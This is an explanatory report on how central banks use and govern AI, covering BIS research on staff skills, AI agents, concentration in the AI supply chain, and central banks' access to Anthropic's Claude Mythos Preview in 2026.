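Central banks' governance of AI lagged behind their use of it. About a third of the central banks had a policy on AI, and another third were writing one. Three quarters restricted which AI tools staff could use. Among central banks in emerging economies, 28 percent had a function that coordinated AI across the institution, compared with 52 percent in advanced economies.

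Central banks' use of AI was most developed in economic research and statistics. Araujo and colleagues found few concrete projects in payments and microprudential supervision, despite high expectations and plentiful data that should make these areas suitable for AI. They attribute slow deployment in general to limited computing infrastructure, inexperience and the need to coordinate several departments. Errors may also matter more in supervision, because a bank may challenge a decision and the supervisor must then explain it, while a researcher can correct a bad forecast before publication.

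Some supervisors have working AI tools. The BIS describes LEX, a Federal Reserve tool that finds relevant passages in millions of files, and ADAM, a Central Bank of Brazil tool that identifies borrowers on whom a lender has understated its likely losses. A BIS publication had summarised both in 2021, so Shreeti and her co-authors were too cautious if they meant that all such risk assessment was far from routine use.

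The community of practice has made less progress. Alberto Naudon, who chaired the committee, concluded from the same survey that the sharing of AI code and models "has yet to mature" (Naudon 2025, *IFC survey on central banks' use of AI and ML*). He presented the slides in February 2025 and they appeared online in July 2026, but the figures are from 2024. In October 2025, the BIS still called the community a "promising way forward".

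A smaller survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, also suggests that central banks are cautious about AI. According to NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar*, it covered ten central banks that manage about $6.5 trillion. More than 60 percent of respondents said AI did not yet support their core operations. finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* adds that those that used it did so mainly for basic work such as summarising data or scanning markets. This is compatible with the 88 percent in the larger survey, because a central bank can let its staff draft text with a chatbot and keep AI away from its investments. With only ten institutions, though, one different answer would move the result by about ten percentage points.

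### Outdated claims about reasoning

In the chapter, the BIS wrote that AI was "not yet able to perform tasks that require logical reasoning and judgment". It relied on a test by two BIS researchers in which language models solved a well-known logic puzzle but failed when small details such as names and dates changed. Shreeti and her co-authors cite the same test as evidence that generative AI can fail at elementary reasoning. Both statements are out of date as descriptions of the best models, which by late 2026 could prove difficult new theorems. Danielsson and Uthemann's remark that AI "merely matches patterns" is also out of date. In October 2025 the BIS still cited the test as a reason for humans to supervise logical tasks.

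The warning about invented facts has held up better. In 2024 the BIS called these "hallucinations" a feature of language models rather than a bug. A year later it expected them to become less common but thought they would be difficult to eliminate.

Stronger reasoning makes Shreeti and her co-authors' reply to the five obstacles more credible, particularly the idea that AI could work out how banks would respond to a policy. But crises are still rare, and the missing data are still unavailable. Danielsson and Uthemann's questions about who is accountable for the decisions of a regulator's AI, and how a bank can challenge them, also remain open however capable the AI is.

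## Staff skills and dependence on AI suppliers in Shreeti's work from 2025

A regulator can answer for its AI only if it employs people who understand it. In the working paper, Shreeti and her co-authors gave one entry in their regulatory grid to building the skills of regulators and industry. According to the BIS chapter of the same month, public institutions often cannot match what private companies pay AI specialists. The working paper was just as brief about competition among AI suppliers. From 2025, Shreeti and co-authors wrote at length about both staff skills and supplier competition.

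### Copilots and agents at a central bank

In April 2025 Shreeti and four BIS colleagues published *Artificial intelligence and human capital* (BIS Bulletin 100; Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues, 2025). It describes two possible futures for central bank staff. In one, they work with "copilots", language-model tools that write code, summarise documents or analyse data when a person asks. In the other, AI agents carry out well-defined tasks with minimal oversight and replace some human roles. Shreeti and colleagues expect copilots to become gradually more independent, so a central bank could move gradually from the first scenario to the second.

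A copilot helps an employee verify a central bank's own transactions, while an agent would do the checking itself. An agent could also gather economic data, produce a forecast and revise it whenever new figures came in, leaving economists to interpret the results.

Agents would also change which skills matter. A person using a copilot can often spot a wrong figure, but an agent may not recover from a badly formatted file or a broken link, so data engineers would spend more time keeping data clean. AI specialists would need to know the central bank's objectives and legal limits well enough to build tools that respect them. Everyone else would need to know how the tools work and where they fail. Bell and colleagues expect more demand for machine learning researchers, engineers, AI ethics officers and AI trainers, and less for people in routine jobs, but they do not estimate how many jobs would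 be gained or lost.

In the bulletin, an agent is a language model that can use a computer. Such agents are more limited than those in the working paper, which might pursue open-ended goals and deepen a financial crisis. Like the BIS chapter, the bulletin leaves out artificial general intelligence, so even its "more radical" scenario is fairly mild.

In both scenarios, the bulletin recommends that people interpret findings and make the important decisions, and that governance rules be built into agents from the start. But junior staff learn to recognise a suspicious transaction partly by checking hundreds of ordinary ones. If an agent takes over that work, the central bank needs another way to train the people who will later supervise the agent. The bulletin recommends training in supervision but does not address this loss of experience.

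### How quickly agents arrived

Bell and colleagues wrote that agents "could transform workflows in the next decade". At the time, leading companies were still testing them, and early versions had mixed results when booking flights and arranging itineraries.

Agents have improved much faster than those tests suggested. By late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But a central bank shouldn't let an agent approve payments just because it is often right, so the bulletin's emphasis on oversight still makes sense.

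Institutions move more slowly, and a tool for bank supervisors that BIS researchers published in August 2026 still works like a copilot. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) use language models to compare the capital rules with the prospectuses of Additional Tier 1 bonds, which absorb losses when a bank is in serious trouble. The procedure ranks possible differences, and a supervisor decides which ones matter. On anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, it found differences that later became important in disputes over investors' losses. However, the test covered only two cases, both famous, and a model might have learned about the disputes in training even though the documents were anonymised.

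A decade was therefore probably too long an estimate for the technology. It may still be about right for central banks.

### Recruitment and training

The bulletin's figures on hiring come mainly from a May 2024 survey of 52 members of the Central Bank Governance Network. Almost 90 percent said recruitment had become harder over the previous five years, and 83 percent said workforce planning had become more complex. Cyber security, IT, data science and AI were among the hardest areas to recruit for. The bulletin attributes the difficulty to private-sector salaries and a perception that central banks offer technical staff little room for promotion.

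About 58 percent of respondents also face legal or regulatory restrictions on recruitment. For 47 percent, these include rules on where staff may come from, such as hiring only through civil service exams, and 43 percent have citizenship requirements, which higher salaries would not overcome.

Bell and colleagues recommend that central banks compete for staff by offering a public mission, unusual data, advanced projects and further education. Contractors can fill short-term gaps, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave and may create security risks. Bell and colleagues therefore prefer a mix of permanent and temporary staff, and they also recommend continuous retraining. In the copilot scenario, staff would learn to work with AI tools and use their output. With agents, training would shift towards technical skills, system management and supervision.

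Retraining is the most practical part of this advice because it usually needs no change in the law, although many central banks doubted that experienced staff could learn new skills and ways of working. The advice on recruitment is less certain. The survey shows that hiring is hard, but the bulletin has no evidence on whether a public mission and interesting data persuade AI engineers to accept lower pay.

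A central bank that cannot hire enough specialists will probably buy more of its AI from outside, and its choice of suppliers is limited.

### Five layers of the AI industry

Shreeti and Gambacorta published a BIS paper on the AI supply chain in March 2025, and EconPapers lists a later version in the *Review of Network Economics*. In a summary, *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), they divide the industry into five layers. The fourth layer is foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses.

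| Layer | Market position in the 2025 summary | What favours large or early firms |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nvidia has over 90 percent | Early entry; software bundled with its chips; high switching costs |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have nearly three quarters | High fixed costs; fees for moving data out; bundled services |
| Training data | Less concentrated; no share given | Private user data, as public data become scarce |
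| Foundation models | Over 300 models, but a handful of leading developers | Cost of training; economies of scale; user inertia |
| Applications | ChatGPT had 60 percent of the chatbot market in 2024 | Early entry; possible "winner takes all" markets |

Nvidia is an example of how a supplier can keep its lead. It originally made its graphics chips for video games, but they also suited the parallel calculations that AI needs. Programmers then learned to use CUDA, a software platform that comes only with Nvidia's chips, so a rival's chip has to be good enough to persuade customers to rewrite their programs.

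The evidence of concentration is strongest for chips and cloud services. Gambacorta and Shreeti wrote that foundation models seemed "more contestable" and noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained a model for much less than GPT-4 cost. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market is weak evidence of concentration in the AI used in finance, because a bank may buy a fraud detector or a trading model instead of a chatbot.

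The authors worry most that the same companies appear in several layers. Large technology companies provided 33 percent of the capital that AI firms raised in 2023, and 67 percent of the funding for generative AI start-ups. The authors describe a "cloud-model-data loop", in which a company with a large cloud business can train better models, the models attract users, and the users' data help train the next models. They acknowledge that extra data may bring diminishing returns, which would weaken the loop.

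They suggest that governments promote data sharing, create public training datasets and invest in open-source models. Governments should also make it cheaper to change cloud provider, harmonise rules between countries and monitor the market regularly. Most of this is work for competition authorities and finance ministries, and the summary has little on what a bank supervisor should do. Having more suppliers also would not remove the danger of herding if most banks chose the same open model.

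The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, is more optimistic. Its *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) accepts that the usual measures show concentration but argues that they may understate competition. AI firms innovate often, attract investment and try many business models. Developers can also adapt an existing open model without paying to train their own, which may suit smaller cloud companies. These points apply best to models and applications, and much less to chips, where Nvidia is dominant.

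### The largest firms and their investments

Shreeti's papers of 2026 are mostly descriptive. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) examines the twenty largest AI firms. The top seven are all listed American companies, and together they are worth more than twice as much as the other thirteen. The paper also uses a language model to read the business descriptions in American companies' annual filings. The listed American giants were active in an average of two of the supply chain's five layers in the early 2000s, and more recently in three to four.

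Ten of these companies accounted for nearly 70 percent of AI producers' recent deals with model developers and a third of their deals with application makers. This supports the earlier paper's claim that large companies are spreading through the supply chain. But a company can be active in a layer without dominating it. The valuations also cover whole companies, and much of Apple's value, for example, comes from phones.

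Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the AI giants compete fiercely and that combining several layers may make them more efficient. They recommend ensuring fair access to data and computing power, supporting common technical standards and the use of several cloud providers, and strengthening competition policy. They also recommend that financial authorities monitor the system's dependence on particular chips, clouds and models, and how the AI giants finance themselves.

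For *The geography of AI firms* (2026), Rishabh and Shreeti built a database of 1,246 AI producers in 32 economies. They started from a commercial database, used a language model to separate companies that produce AI from those that only use it, and checked the results by hand. Nearly 700 of the firms are in the United States, around 250 in China and 59 in the euro area. Most economies specialise. Taiwan and South Korea, for example, focus mainly on computing hardware, and Israel and Canada on applications.

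Buying only from domestic suppliers across all five layers is therefore unrealistic for most central banks. Investment does little to change this, because American AI firms make 64 percent of their deals at home and Chinese ones 74 percent, and in most economies AI firms mainly invest in the layer they already occupy. Rishabh and Shreeti offer the data to governments that are considering "sovereign AI" but do not tell them what to build. Their database excludes companies worth less than $500 million, so it can't show how easily small firms enter the market.

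The newest of these papers, *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Zhang, 2026), which EconPapers also lists under Shreeti's name, reports that 28.7 percent of AI firms' investment deals from 2021 to 2025, measured by value, went to other AI firms. Of the investment that AI firms received, 55.2 percent came from other AI firms. These shares measure how much the industry invests in itself, but do not by themselves establish that money returns to the investor.

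The BIS's 2026 annual report describes deals in which a large cloud company takes a stake in an AI developer, and the developer commits to buying chips or computing power from that company for years (Fortune, 2026). The cloud company's sales then depend partly on its own investment. If the developer fails to attract customers, the cloud company can lose both the investment and the sales. The BIS says firms disclose the terms of these deals poorly and warns that disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing".

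Financial ties between AI firms complicate the advice to use several suppliers. If a bank rents computing power from one company and a model from another, and the first company finances the second, both could get into trouble at the same time. The bank may therefore have spread its risk less than it thinks. Supervisors can't see these ties from the bank's contracts alone, which is a good reason for them to watch the AI firms' finances.

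### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Central banks' dependence on AI suppliers faced a practical test in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic limited access because attackers could use the model too. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations, roughly 50 at first, use the model to repair their own systems. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the few organisations that Anthropic named.

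On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about the model, according to press reports cited by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026). Ten days later, The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) quoted Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, calling it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Bailey wanted regulators to evaluate the threat quickly. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have access to the model, partly to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg Law, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026).

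Late that month a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2026) indicated that European banks would get access soon. They were still waiting on 19 May, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Retail Banker International, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had by then agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses the model had found. A briefing is useful, but it does not let a central bank use the model to test its own systems.

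Even the Federal Reserve had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model for at least three months after warning the banks about it, according to CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). On 15 July Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that the Fed was still asking and that "we are not the deciders as to who has access". CNBC could not establish whether the Fed got the model afterwards.

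This is hard to reconcile with an earlier Bloomberg story. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that the Fed and another bank regulator had paused some examinations while "both regulators and banks test the new technology". That phrase may refer to other agencies or other models. Warsh's public testimony is better evidence about the Fed's own access than Bloomberg's unnamed sources are.

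The episode supports Shreeti's concern about dependence, but for somewhat different reasons from those in her papers. Foundation models were supposed to be among the more contestable layers, yet counting 300 models would not have shown that one company controlled access to the tool authorities urgently wanted. Anthropic was also restricting a dangerous capability, so cheaper switching between cloud providers or public training data would have made little difference. Governments can cut off access too. In June an American export control order made Anthropic disable two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though officials later relaxed and then lifted the controls.

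An agreement that gave central banks and supervisors early access to such models would have addressed the problem more directly. The harm from the delay is harder to judge. In June, Anthropic added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to the programme. When a software company in the programme repairs a flaw, its customers benefit even if they don't have access to the model, but those repairs would not have helped the Fed find flaws in software it wrote itself.

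### Open-weight models as an alternative

A central bank can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where no supplier can withdraw it. In July, CNBC reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had beaten American rivals on some benchmarks. In January, the head of Google DeepMind had said that Chinese models were only months behind American ones, a remark that Frost and colleagues cite.

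A lag of a few months hardly matters for summarising documents or cleaning statistics, so the worry about depending on a few model developers looks overstated for these tasks. Cyber defence is different because attackers can download an open model on the same day as the central bank. Project Glasswing was valuable because it gave defenders a head start, which an open model cannot give them.

Using an open model still requires powerful chips, most likely Nvidia's, or capacity from a cloud provider. It also requires engineers who can install, adapt and secure the model, and they are among the people central banks find hardest to hire.
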